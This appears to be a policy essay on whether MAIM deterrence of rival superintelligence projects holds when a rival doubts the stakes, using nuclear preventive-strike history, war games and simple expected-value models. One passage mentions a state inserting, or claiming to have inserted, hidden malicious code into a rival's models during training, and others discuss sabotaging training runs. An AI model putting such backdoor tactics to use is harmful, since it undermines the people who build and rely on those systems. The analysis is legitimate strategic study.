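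That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief and the son of its president, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid a repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier. In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It required many flights, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

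### Robert Johnson's case for living with the bomb

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states". The United States could strike China with nuclear weapons, while China could not reach the United States. Using the bomb first would risk devastating retaliation, so China would probably do so only if the mainland came under serious attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his judgment that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry". Johnson expected America's military problems in Asia to stay much as they were, with small border wars and Chinese support for revolutions.

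Johnson took the political danger more seriously. China's neighbours might lose faith in American protection, so he wanted Washington to reassure them and be able to respond quickly to small attacks without nuclear weapons. He thought this would require little beyond what the United States was already doing.

His confidence depended on American superiority, much as a doubtful rival today might depend on its own nuclear weapons. George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, later attacked this part of the argument, pointing out that losing two or three top cities would devastate the United States far more than it would China. If so, even a small Chinese arsenal might make Washington more cautious.

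In April 1964 Johnson completed a top-secret study of ways to attack the programme. American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely. Taiwan could not manage an air raid without American help, which would be hard to disguise, and nobody had agents in China who could do the job on the ground. A team of 100 saboteurs dropped by Taiwanese aircraft could cause great damage but would not completely destroy a plant.

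Johnson thought that even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He concluded that the threat did not justify "great political costs or high military risks", and preferred to keep covert attack in reserve in case China openly attacked another country.

Johnson also warned that the United States might not have found all the targets, and the problem was worse than he knew. American analysts wrongly assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they believed that Baotou housed the reactor to make it. The bomb used enriched uranium, and the enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory batch by mid-January 1964. Johnson thought that plant was unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. A raid on Baotou might have caused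 some delay, because the site made a material used in enrichment, but would have left Lanzhou running.

The people who feared China most also made mistakes. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, Burr and Richelson (2001) describe a February 1961 memorandum in which US Air Force planners said that China might conduct a nuclear test later that year. The test came more than three years after the memorandum. The CIA then erred in the other direction, and in August 1964 it still expected no test before the end of the year.

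### Why Washington let the test go ahead

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's chief advisers decided they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The president agreed the same day. China exploded its first bomb on October 16.

The title of The Diplomat's article credits the State Department study with preventing a nuclear war, and some evidence suggests that the study mattered. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was impressed when he reviewed it in 1963, and the following spring he sent the president a short summary of Robert Johnson's thinking. Robert Komer, a White House official, told Bundy that if China stayed cautious, "there would be less incentive for us" to attack.

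But Kennedy probably never saw the 1963 study, and the president's copy of the 1964 one has no marks showing that he or Bundy read it. Bundy complained that another paper summarising Johnson's views "defused the issue too much". Burr and Richelson say only that State Department analysts may have helped to discourage an attack. The president had other reasons to hold back. He was campaigning as the peace candidate, he wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam, and he had no Soviet partner for an attack.

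The meeting of September 15 suggests that disbelief was only part of the explanation. The same advisers who rejected an attack by the United States alone wanted to ask Moscow about joint steps, including a possible agreement on preventive military action. They would have had no reason to ask if they thought the bomb harmless, so they seem to have considered it worth stopping if the drawbacks of acting were small enough. That is consistent with the threshold rule for a moderately worried state. The president may have expected a refusal, though, in which case he had little to lose by asking. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador refused to discuss the idea.

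The advisers also left open the possibility of striking the nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason. In November Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Joint Chiefs that the sites would be worth targeting if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. He considered China's nuclear capability the greater threat in the long run.

While tolerating China's weapons programme, the United States flew spy planes and satellites over the country and used trade controls to keep advanced technology from the programme. Officials also spread the idea in Asia that the programme was behind schedule, so that people would react to a test by wondering why it had taken so long. Rusk vetoed a proposal to help India test a bomb first. Shortly before the Chinese test, a State Department analyst leaked the news to a television network so that the test would not come as a surprise.

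Robert Johnson's forecast proved much better than Kennedy's. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the bomb did not lead it to attack its neighbours. Some American officials still favoured force. In 1965 the US Navy suggested sinking a Chinese missile submarine on its first voyage, because it believed China was only a few years from having a basic submarine-launched missile. China did not test-launch one from a submarine until the early 1980s.

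The Soviet Union became more alarmed about China as the United States became less so. In August 1969, during fighting on the border, Moscow threatened to attack China's nuclear forces. China had the bomb by then, so the attack Khrushchev's successors had to consider was far more dangerous than the one he had declined to discuss.

### Israel, Iraq and Syria

In 1981 Israel's air force destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, expressed no doubt about the threat. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes him as saying that Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and that the Jewish people would have suffered another Holocaust. Begin said this after the raid, when he had to defend it, so he may have sounded more certain than he had been. But Israel had feared Iraq for years. Iraq had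 fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and as early as 1977 Israel had asked Iran to join it in attacking Iraq's nuclear sites.

Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, although Iraq was not close to having a bomb. The reactor was officially civilian, and international safeguards were supposed to make military use difficult. Israel relied on its own reading of Saddam's intentions, and the attack was practical because there was only one target. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and France afterwards refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme.

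How much time Israel gained is still disputed. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had many nuclear facilities, and some escaped American bombing partly because the United States didn't know they existed.

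Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor is a useful comparison because two governments considered the same target. That year Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, which North Korea was helping Syria to build. Bush thought that his air force could destroy it easily, but refused because an attack without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor itself that September. It had fought several wars against Syria, had much more to fear from a Syrian bomb than the United States did, and was willing to accept the political consequences.

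In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq on a confident but mistaken belief about its weapons. American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A country without a dangerous project may be unable to prove it to a government that has already decided the project exists.

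### What predicts an attack

These cases might be unusual, so political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns across the whole record. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) summarises a statistical study they published in 2010. The study covers 1941 to 2000 and includes every strike on nuclear facilities, in war and in peace, as well as every known case in which a government seriously considered a strike but held back. The second group is needed to show what separates governments that attack from those that only consider it.

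They found that governments are much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian state's programme than a democracy's. An actual attack typically also requires a history of violent conflict between the two states. Fuhrmann's explanation is that leaders fear a dictator will use the bomb recklessly and an old enemy will use it to settle old disputes. How threatening a programme looks also depends on how similar the two states' foreign policy interests are.

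Fuhrmann suggests two further influences, the chance of success and what the attacker stands to lose, but notes that many of the related factors were statistically insignificant. Leaders may still consider these factors. Attacks are rare, so there may be too few cases to detect an effect, and governments may abandon hopeless plans before anyone records them.

In several of the near-attacks, fear of the consequences or the lack of a partner seems to have been decisive. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African plant, and Washington did not respond positively. In 1994 the United States was ready to risk war to stop North Korea's programme, according to William Perry,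 then the defence secretary, but a diplomatic bargain ended the crisis.

We can learn little about sceptical governments from a list of near-attacks, because a government that never worries about a programme never plans to bomb it. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear sites, although Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the fact that the two countries had not fought a major war. Many other cases of indifference must have left no record.

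Past wars and authoritarian rule are only indirect measures of what leaders believe. In 1964 China was authoritarian and had fought the United States in Korea a decade earlier, yet Washington did not attack its nuclear programme. All the strikes on non-nuclear states in Fuhrmann's survey had undemocratic targets. For AI, the same two factors suggest that an American attack on a Chinese project is more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one, although MAIM's critics and defenders mostly discuss a Chinese attack.

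### Iran as a test of the theory

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied. Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. Iran had also spread its nuclear programme over many sites, some perhaps secret, and had enough skilled people to rebuild what it lost. The last two heads of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had suggested that a nuclear-armed Iran would not threaten Israel's existence. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu disagreed and said he would never let his people "live in the shadow of annihilation".

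Saboteurs had already tried a less violent method, a computer worm called Stuxnet that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but the enrichment programme survived. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected.

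In June 2025, with Netanyahu again in office, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and the United States joined in. The attack fit the pattern that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found better than it fit their forecast. Iran and Israel had attacked each other directly in 2024, so they now had the history of violence that was missing in 2012. But Israel and the United States attacked even though Iran's programme was still spread over many sites and the prospects for lasting success were poor. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026.

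Expert scepticism didn't prevent the US bombing of Iran either. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. President Trump publicly dismissed that assessment in June, a few days before he ordered the bombing. A state developing superintelligence could make a serious mistake if it relied on the doubts of a rival's analysts and the rival's leader did not share them.

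### Why a data centre is a harder case than a reactor

Most targets of these attacks were weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann lists several governments that considered striking a nuclear-armed state's facilities, but he describes only one actual attempt, during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, and missed by a wide margin. No country in his survey bombed a nuclear-armed opponent's programme in peacetime, which is what the upper rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder would require of China or the United States.

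An attack on a rival's AI projects would also have to hit far more targets than Israel's attacks did. Israel needed to destroy one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could strike the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Robert Johnson worried about the same problem when he considered attacking several Chinese plants at nearly the same moment.

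Johnson and Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how China would behave once it had a nuclear bomb, but they all knew what such a bomb would do to a city. Officials who disagree about superintelligence may not even agree on what the finished system could do. Johnson correctly predicted Chinese restraint, but he was judging a weapon that had existed for almost twenty years, and his own country had thousands of them. His success is therefore only limited support for a sceptic today.

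Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the strikes that did delay a programme came well before the threat was imminent, when they had the weakest justification in international law. A government that doubts the threat is least likely to act that early, because it has seen the least evidence of danger.

### Sabotage in war games

War games can at least have players respond to an AI project instead of a reactor. Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the United States and China compete to build advanced AI. The two sides have commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects have continued at a slower pace. Abecassis had not seen espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes stop AI development in these games, though he calls his sample limited.

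He gives practical reasons to expect the same outside a game. Developers closely monitor a model during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could return to an earlier saved version. A Stuxnet-like weapon would have to work on different types of hardware owned by different organisations, and operators could cut the power before it spread to everything.

Mutual sabotage may not help the side that is behind. Suppose the leading project needs another 12 months and the follower needs 18. If sabotage destroys a quarter of the leader's progress from each month, the leader takes 12/0.75 = 16 months, and the gap shrinks from six months to two. But if the leader does the same to the follower, the follower takes 18/0.75 = 24 months and the gap grows to eight. Both sides gain time to prepare their defences, but the follower ends up further behind than if neither had attacked.

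In this pattern sabotage becomes a routine part of competition. A sceptical rival might cause a similar recurring nuisance, but here even rivals that took superintelligence seriously did not stop each other. MIRI therefore wants states to draw their red lines earlier, for example around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A sceptical rival would have even less reason to attack that early.

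RAND's exercises focus more on how officials reason. Predd and colleagues report on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, part of the Day After AGI series. A facilitator plays the US national security adviser, and the participants receive intelligence reports about an urgent crisis. They work out what it means for American security, discuss options their staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the president. In these exercises, belief in a first-mover advantage was associated with more aggressive advice but may not have caused it, since people who already favour forceful policies may also be more inclined to believe that coming second would be disastrous.

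These players also start with information that a real government might ignore. RAND presents its scenario as both a crisis and a sign that transformative AI may be coming, and people who design such games often want to raise awareness of AI's catastrophic risks. A player who has set aside a day to discuss AGI is unlikely to ignore it, but a real minister could leave a report about it unread or accept an assurance from the country's own technology companies that they will soon catch up. To study that kind of rival, a game would need at least one team whose briefing gave it good reasons to think that nothing unusual was happening.

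## How the developing state reads a rival's doubt

A rival's beliefs about a foreign superintelligence project determine whether it attacks, but the developing state decides whether to go ahead based on its guess about those beliefs. A terrified rival will therefore not deter the project if it hides its fear, and a rival with no fear might deter it if the developing state thinks the rival is frightened. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept this, writing that each side's readiness to maim the other's projects must be "common knowledge", meaning that each side knows about it and knows that the other knows.

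Washington now has little reason to think that Beijing is ready to sabotage an American superintelligence project. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese thinking describe experts who see AI competition as a gradual contest, and an American president who read them would not expect a missile strike.

### Four combinations of belief

If both states expect decisive advantage, as MAIM assumes, the developing state may hold back because it knows how frightened the rival is. It may also hurry because, as Mazarr points out, reaching superintelligence before the attack could allow it to prevent the attack altogether. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and could easily misread what it sees.

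If the developing state expects decisive advantage and its rival does not, the developing state will probably race. The rival might steal models or tamper with some training runs, but it sees no reason to risk a war. This case is probably the closest to the situation in 2026. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes American national security circles as seeing a sprint to a clear finish line, while Chinese officials talk mostly about putting AI to use. The developing state also has a reason to keep its rival calm, for example by describing an intelligence recursion as a productivity tool.

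A surprise attack is most likely when the rival expects superintelligence to bring decisive advantage and the developing state does not. Suppose an American company hands its research over to AI to build a better coding assistant, and Washington regards this as a business decision. Beijing sees it as the start of a recursion and protests, but American officials mistake the protest for another complaint about chip controls. When Beijing attacks, they do not know why. Such an attack would be regrettable because a state that expects little from superintelligence would lose little by holding back.

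If neither state expects superintelligence to bring decisive advantage, they will compete for customers and spy on each other much as they do now. They don't need deterrence unless both are wrong. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) allows that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable, so one state could build up a dangerous lead before either government changes its mind.

In each case, the outcome also depends on whether the developing state reads the rival correctly:

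| Who expects decisive advantage | Developing state reads the rival correctly | Developing state misreads the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Restraint, or a rush to finish first | A race, then an attack it did not expect |
| Only the developing state | A race with little opposition | Restraint in the face of an empty threat |
| Only the rival | Restraint at little cost | A surprise attack |
| Neither | Ordinary competition | Needless secrecy and fortification |

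MAIM's advocates would be satisfied if the developing state held back because of a threat its rival wouldn't carry out. Their proposal can therefore work even if the rival doubts that superintelligence would bring decisive advantage, as long as the developing state doesn't learn of that doubt.

### What racing is worth

Suppose that racing would gain the developing state 100 if nobody interfered. Only a convinced rival attacks, and the developing state puts the chance that its rival is convinced at q. An attack halves the project's chance of success, which cuts the expected gain to 50. It also does further harm K, perhaps by wrecking part of the power grid. The expected value of racing is then

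(1 − q) × 100 + q × (50 − K) = 100 − 50q − Kq.

If K is zero, racing is worth 100 against a rival that is certainly unconvinced and 50 against one that is certainly convinced, so it is always worthwhile. If K is 150, racing is worth 100 − 200q and is no longer worthwhile once q reaches 0.5.

When K = 0, the threat is pure denial, and the RAND commentary explains why it fails. Rehman and his co-authors write that halting a project is essentially as bad for a state as suffering a MAIM attack, since it loses the programme either way. The state may as well continue the project. Hendrycks and Khoja also can't count on the cost of protection to slow the project, because a state that puts q near zero won't bother with protection.

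The example leaves out the cost of the project, and including it helps MAIM. If the project costs 30, racing is worth 70 − 50q, which is still 20 when an attack is certain. But if an attack were sure to destroy the project, racing would be worth 70 − 100q, which falls to zero at q = 0.7. So denial can work alone if sabotage is very effective, the project is expensive compared with the prize, and the developing state is fairly sure that its rival is convinced. Abecassis of MIRI expects sabotage only to delay a project, and thinks delay is too weak a threat to deter a state that hopes for world dominance. If that is right, MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment, with a much greater risk of escalation.

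Harsher punishment can make up for some uncertainty about whether the rival is convinced. In general, racing stops being worthwhile when q reaches 100/(50 + K). If Washington thought there was only a one in five chance that Beijing was convinced, K would have to be 450 to deter it, or four and a half times the value of the prize. Threats that large are hard to believe from anyone, and particularly from a government that may not think the project matters.

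The developing state might also think that its rival would probably sabotage the project but probably not punish it further. Suppose the state expects sabotage with a probability of 60 percent and the additional harm of 150 from punishment with a probability of only 20 percent. Racing is then worth 100 − (0.6 × 50) − (0.2 × 150) = 40, so the state goes ahead.

Delaney's first two estimates together imply a 42 percent chance that China will expect disempowerment and then seriously delay American AI. If Washington used that figure for q, with K at 150, racing would still be worth 16. The second estimate also counts delays that do less harm than K, so the real incentive to race would be stronger.

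More rivals would make racing less attractive because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, one convinced rival is enough to trigger sabotage. If China and Russia each had an independent 30 percent chance of being convinced, there would be a 51 percent chance that at least one was. That would barely be enough to deter the project when K is 150, assuming either country could do the same damage.

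A developing state that also doubts superintelligence would bring decisive advantage should be easier to deter. If it expects to gain only 20 from racing, and everything else stays the same, racing is worth 20 − 10q − 150q. This falls to zero at q = 0.125, so the state would hold back if it saw even a one-in-eight chance of an attack. But officials who find the idea of decisive advantage far-fetched may assume that foreign officials do too, and put q at 0.02, which is too low to deter them.

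Even if the developing state believes the threat, it may hide the project instead of stopping it. Delaney notes that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, its best course might be to avoid racing *visibly*. Suppose q is 0.7 and K is 150. An open race is worth −40. If secrecy halves the chance that the rival finds the project in time, a hidden race is worth 100 − 200 × 0.35 = 30. Secrecy would probably slow the work, but it would have to reduce the project's value considerably before restraint looked better.

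### Feigned alarm

A rival that isn't worried about decisive advantage could still gain by pretending to be worried. If the bluff worked, the leader would slow down and the rival could catch up. Or the rival might get chips or access to models in exchange for dropping its objections. This is an instance of Fearon's private information problem.

The developing state knows this too, so it will discount what it hears. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action, so Washington might take a real one for a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney add that low trust between the two countries makes honest communication harder to believe.

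How much a warning should change the developing state's mind depends on how often an unconvinced rival would issue the same warning. Suppose Washington initially sees a 20 percent chance that Beijing is convinced superintelligence would bring decisive advantage. It also thinks a convinced Beijing would issue a public warning 90 percent of the time and an unconvinced one 60 percent of the time, because issuing one takes little effort. Out of 100 cases, Beijing is convinced in 20 and warns in 18 of them. It is unconvinced in 80 and warns in 48. Beijing is therefore convinced in 18 of the 66 cases with a warning, so a warning should raise Washington's estimate from 20 to 27 percent.

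The same method gives very different results for other behaviour. The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts from the original estimate of 20 percent:

| What Beijing does | Probability if convinced | Probability if unconvinced | Washington's new estimate that Beijing is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a public warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Keeps quiet | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Secretly tampers with a training run | 80% | 50% | 29% |
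| Openly attacks a power plant | 30% | 1% | 88% |

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that when other communication has failed, a state can escalate early to signal that a line has been crossed. The table suggests that this works only on the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. Even a doubtful rival has good reasons to tamper with training runs, so an American company that found intruders would learn little about what Beijing expects from superintelligence. With K at 150, an estimate of 29 percent would not stop the project. An open attack on a power plant would raise the estimate far above the 50 percent needed, but an unconvinced rival will almost never launch one.

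The reply that appeals to early escalation therefore holds for a convinced rival that others have wrongly judged to be calm, because that rival can keep escalating until the developing state believes it. A rival that is bluffing has to stop when the next step would do it more harm than the bluff is worth, and the developing state then knows more about the rival's doubt than before.

One bluff might work even if China doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American models during training, or simply claim to have done so. Washington might then hesitate to trust its own AI with military tasks, which it would need to do to get a decisive advantage. The claim would be easy to make and hard to disprove. But it would make the finished system less useful rather than deter anyone from building it, and American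 engineers would presumably start again from clean data if they took the claim seriously.

### Feigned calm

A rival convinced that superintelligence would bring decisive advantage is tempted to feign doubt. If it intends to attack, showing alarm would give the developing state time to scatter its chips, harden its data centres and look for intruders. Feigning doubt may also keep American models and chips available for longer, which would help the rival's own project.

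A rival that feigns calm, however, gives up on deterrence. In the table, its silence lowers Washington's estimate to 6 percent, which makes racing look almost free of risk. Such a rival has decided it would rather stop the project by force than persuade the other state not to start.

The less anyone believes a rival's warnings, the more reason it has to attack without one. If a public warning would raise Washington's estimate that the threat is real only from 20 to 27 percent, it would not prevent the race, and the rival would lose the advantage of surprise. So a developing state that dismisses every warning as a bluff makes a surprise attack more likely, because a frightened rival then has nothing to gain by giving a warning.

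The developing state should therefore be careful about inferring doubt from a rival's calm. The table assumes that a convinced Beijing would rarely keep quiet. If it were as likely to keep quiet as an unconvinced Beijing, silence would leave the estimate at 20 percent. Governments also have ordinary reasons to sound confident, particularly when they are a few months behind.

### Abecassis's seven conditions

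Abecassis draws on Mazarr's work on deterrence for a checklist of what a successful deterrent needs:

1. The other state cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It credibly has the capability to carry out its threat.
5. It credibly has the will to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the other state would gain.
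7. The other state responds to costs and benefits.

He judges that MAIM has serious trouble with most of these even if the threatening state is convinced that superintelligence would bring decisive advantage. Doubt makes some of them worse and doesn't affect others.

A rival's doubt that superintelligence would bring decisive advantage hardly affects its ability to sabotage a project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI, or cyber commands to prepare attacks on data centres, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. That seems right, because a government can have excellent plans for attacking a project that its leaders think is a waste of money.

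Preparations for an attack are much better evidence that a rival could carry it out than that it would. Armed forces plan many attacks that their governments never order, as the US Joint Chiefs of Staff did before Washington let China's 1964 nuclear test go ahead. If American spies found that China had rehearsed an attack on data centres in Virginia, they would learn that China could carry it out, but they would still have to guess whether its leaders would order it.

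Hendrycks and Khoja also say that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones, many of whom already understand the argument for MAIM. They are replying to Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis, who object that powerful states may lack the foresight to act. But a state's leaders decide whether to attack, and they might disagree with their analysts or never read the report, so the developing state has to estimate what the leaders think.

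Wildeford and Delaney give another reason to question a rival's will to carry out sabotage. The 2018 US nuclear posture review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The Chinese government might accept that risk if it were convinced that a US superintelligence project would leave China dominated. If it doubted this, it would be risking nuclear war to prevent something it didn't expect to happen, and Washington can work out that this makes an attack less likely.

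Doubt also reduces the harm the rival can threaten. If the rival will go no further than covert sabotage, K is close to 0, and at K = 0 racing is always the better choice. The rival also has trouble communicating a red line because it may not have one, since officials who think a recursion would stall have no reason to forbid it.

A rival that doubts the danger will still photograph a data centre by satellite, but it may not assign its best analysts to the pictures. Abecassis points out that monitoring poses a circular problem even for a rival convinced of the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of an attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But a state that can't see whether the other has crossed the line gets little leverage from threatening to respond to the crossing, so it needs the inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to win them. Abecassis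 thinks the state would have to threaten something else, such as non-AI assets, which states would resist as blackmail. A rival that doubted the danger would be very unlikely to make such threats.

The remaining two conditions don't depend on the rival's beliefs. Whether a state can reach superintelligence without crossing a given line is a technical matter. Whether it responds to incentives depends on its own politics. Abecassis worries that governments may let private companies continue because they fear that interfering would ruin their chance of winning. But he also thinks that leaders are often averse to risk, which could help MAIM because they might give up a gamble even if it seemed favourable. That aversion only helps if they see a risk, and a calm rival gives them little reason to see one.

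### Crossing a red line slowly

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection about red lines is that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear missile launch. They ask when China would decide that America's gradual progress towards superintelligence had gone too far. Delaney imagines the United States slowly adding computing power and enlarging its training runs so that no single step provokes a response. Strategists call this salami slicing.

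The preferred red line, an intelligence recursion, has the same weakness. Abecassis expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly. AI might do 60 percent of a company's research in January, 70 percent in May and 95 percent by the following spring, with people still signing off on the results. Nobody could name the day the research became fully autonomous. He adds that new models improve broadly, so one trained to write ordinary software will probably also be better at AI research, and that developers can keep extending a model's abilities after training. Even the developers have trouble predicting the results, and a foreign government has to predict them from a distance.

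Hendrycks replied in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be discernible, and that such a recursion would take months. Diplomats and experts could refine the line over time. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if drawing the line at a recursion proved too late, better monitoring would let states commit to earlier lines.

Whether slicing works depends a lot on what the rival believes. Suppose each step raises Beijing's estimate of the risk of domination by two percentage points, from 5 percent to 7, then 9. A government that took the danger seriously would keep track of the total and eventually find an attack worthwhile, even if the last step was as small as the others. A sceptical government keeps no running total. It is waiting for an event dramatic enough to change its mind, and slicing avoids creating one. The tactic therefore mostly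 exploits existing doubt. Communicating about red lines will not fix this, because the officials American diplomats would be talking to have not set any.

### Whether an ambiguous threat can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO territory. It is unclear what a jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

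These are good arguments against demanding a precise threshold, and they show how ambiguity can deter. If, for example, a convinced rival might attack at any of ten stages of a project and the developing state can't tell which, that state runs some risk at each stage and may stop well before the end.

But in all these examples the other side knows that the threatening state cares. Russia knows, for instance, that Americans value their electricity. The same is true of Taiwan, which Abecassis uses to illustrate his framework. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would fight, but its interest in the island is clear, and so is the implicit line, a large-scale attack. When the rival may be unconvinced, the developing state is unsure whether a line exists. At q = 0.1, if the line is equally likely to be at any of the ten stages, the developing state faces a 1 percent risk of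 attack at each stage and 10 percent over the whole project. That is a small risk for a state that expects to gain decisive advantage.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede something close to this, agreeing that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too empty to affect anyone's expectations. Asked in the interview published by Lawfare whether a dangerous capability would trigger sabotage, Hendrycks said it would depend. That answer is a warning when it comes from a government everyone knows is frightened, but a government that has spent two years promoting cheap AI for factories would sound as if it had not thought about the question.

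The reply that appeals to ambiguity therefore holds only if the developing state already thinks the rival's leaders are convinced that superintelligence would bring decisive advantage. A rival can use ambiguity to hide its threshold and, with luck, to hide its doubt for a while. But if it is indifferent, it cannot use ambiguity to persuade a well-informed state that it would go to war.

### Mutual understanding and changing norms

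Wildeford and Delaney also object that MAIM lacks the shared understanding that made nuclear deterrence work. People regard training an AI as a normal activity and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. For MAIM to work, both governments would have to see a very large training run as something like an act of war, and each would have to know that the other did.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Their reply assumes that the rival believes it is defending itself. If Beijing sabotaged an American project only to stay level in a commercial race, its leaders would know that the claim of self-defence was false, and Washington would have good grounds for treating the sabotage as aggression. That would make American retaliation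 more likely and a sceptical Beijing even less willing to attempt sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, after which governments would find it easy to justify disrupting a foreign project. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay by MAIM's three authors, likewise predicts that deterrence will become the default as nations "wake up". They may well be right that the doubt will go away. But while the rival's leaders remain unconvinced, this prediction gives the developing state no reason for restraint, and may even give it a reason to hurry and finish before they are convinced.

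The problem looks much the same when China is the developing state and the United States makes the threat. The TIME essay says the United States must make clear its own threat against destabilizing foreign projects. Yet in August 2026 CNAS was still recommending an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which suggests that Washington hasn't decided. The same paper advises the government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. That advice is sensible for a country that might come second, but a Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that influential Americans expect to live with a Chinese AGI, and lower the estimate of q.

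## What happens if the rival changes its mind late

A government that ignores a foreign superintelligence project this year may fear it next year. If that happens while an attack would still work, MAIM will have the worried rival it depends on, though later than intended. If it happens after that, the developing state will have raced without opposition and may then face a panicked rival.

The evidence needed to change a government's mind depends on why it doubted that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. A government that expects gradual progress would have to see progress speed up, which could show in test scores and company reports well before superintelligence exists. One that expects to copy the leader quickly would notice when its copies stopped keeping pace, or when the leader stopped selling access to its best models. A government that relies on its nuclear weapons for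 safety would probably learn of its mistake last. Only something like an opponent tracking its submarines or breaking into its command network would prove it wrong, and an opponent who could do either would hide it.

Even good evidence may take time to persuade governments. The Modern War Institute expects a "delayed and iterative process of acceptance" and doubts that they will recognise superintelligence in a single moment.

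### Why progress is hard to see from outside

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in AI Frontiers that MAIM needs rivals to observe each other's progress much better than they probably can. Governments will watch chips, computing power and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a new algorithm, a new design or a way of learning from less data. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

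The work is also scattered. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories at the frontier, some with several sites, and a spy agency has to guess which of them matter. He thinks American agencies have the harder job, because Chinese companies must help their government on request and China's counterintelligence services face few legal limits. If the United States is the doubting rival, it may therefore take longer than China would to discover that it was wrong.

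Spying can make matters worse too. Spies who learn how far a project has got can also steal its methods, so the victim may not believe that they only wanted reassurance. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to spread false reports that its project is going badly. A sceptical government would be easy to fool, since the reports would agree with what it already thought.

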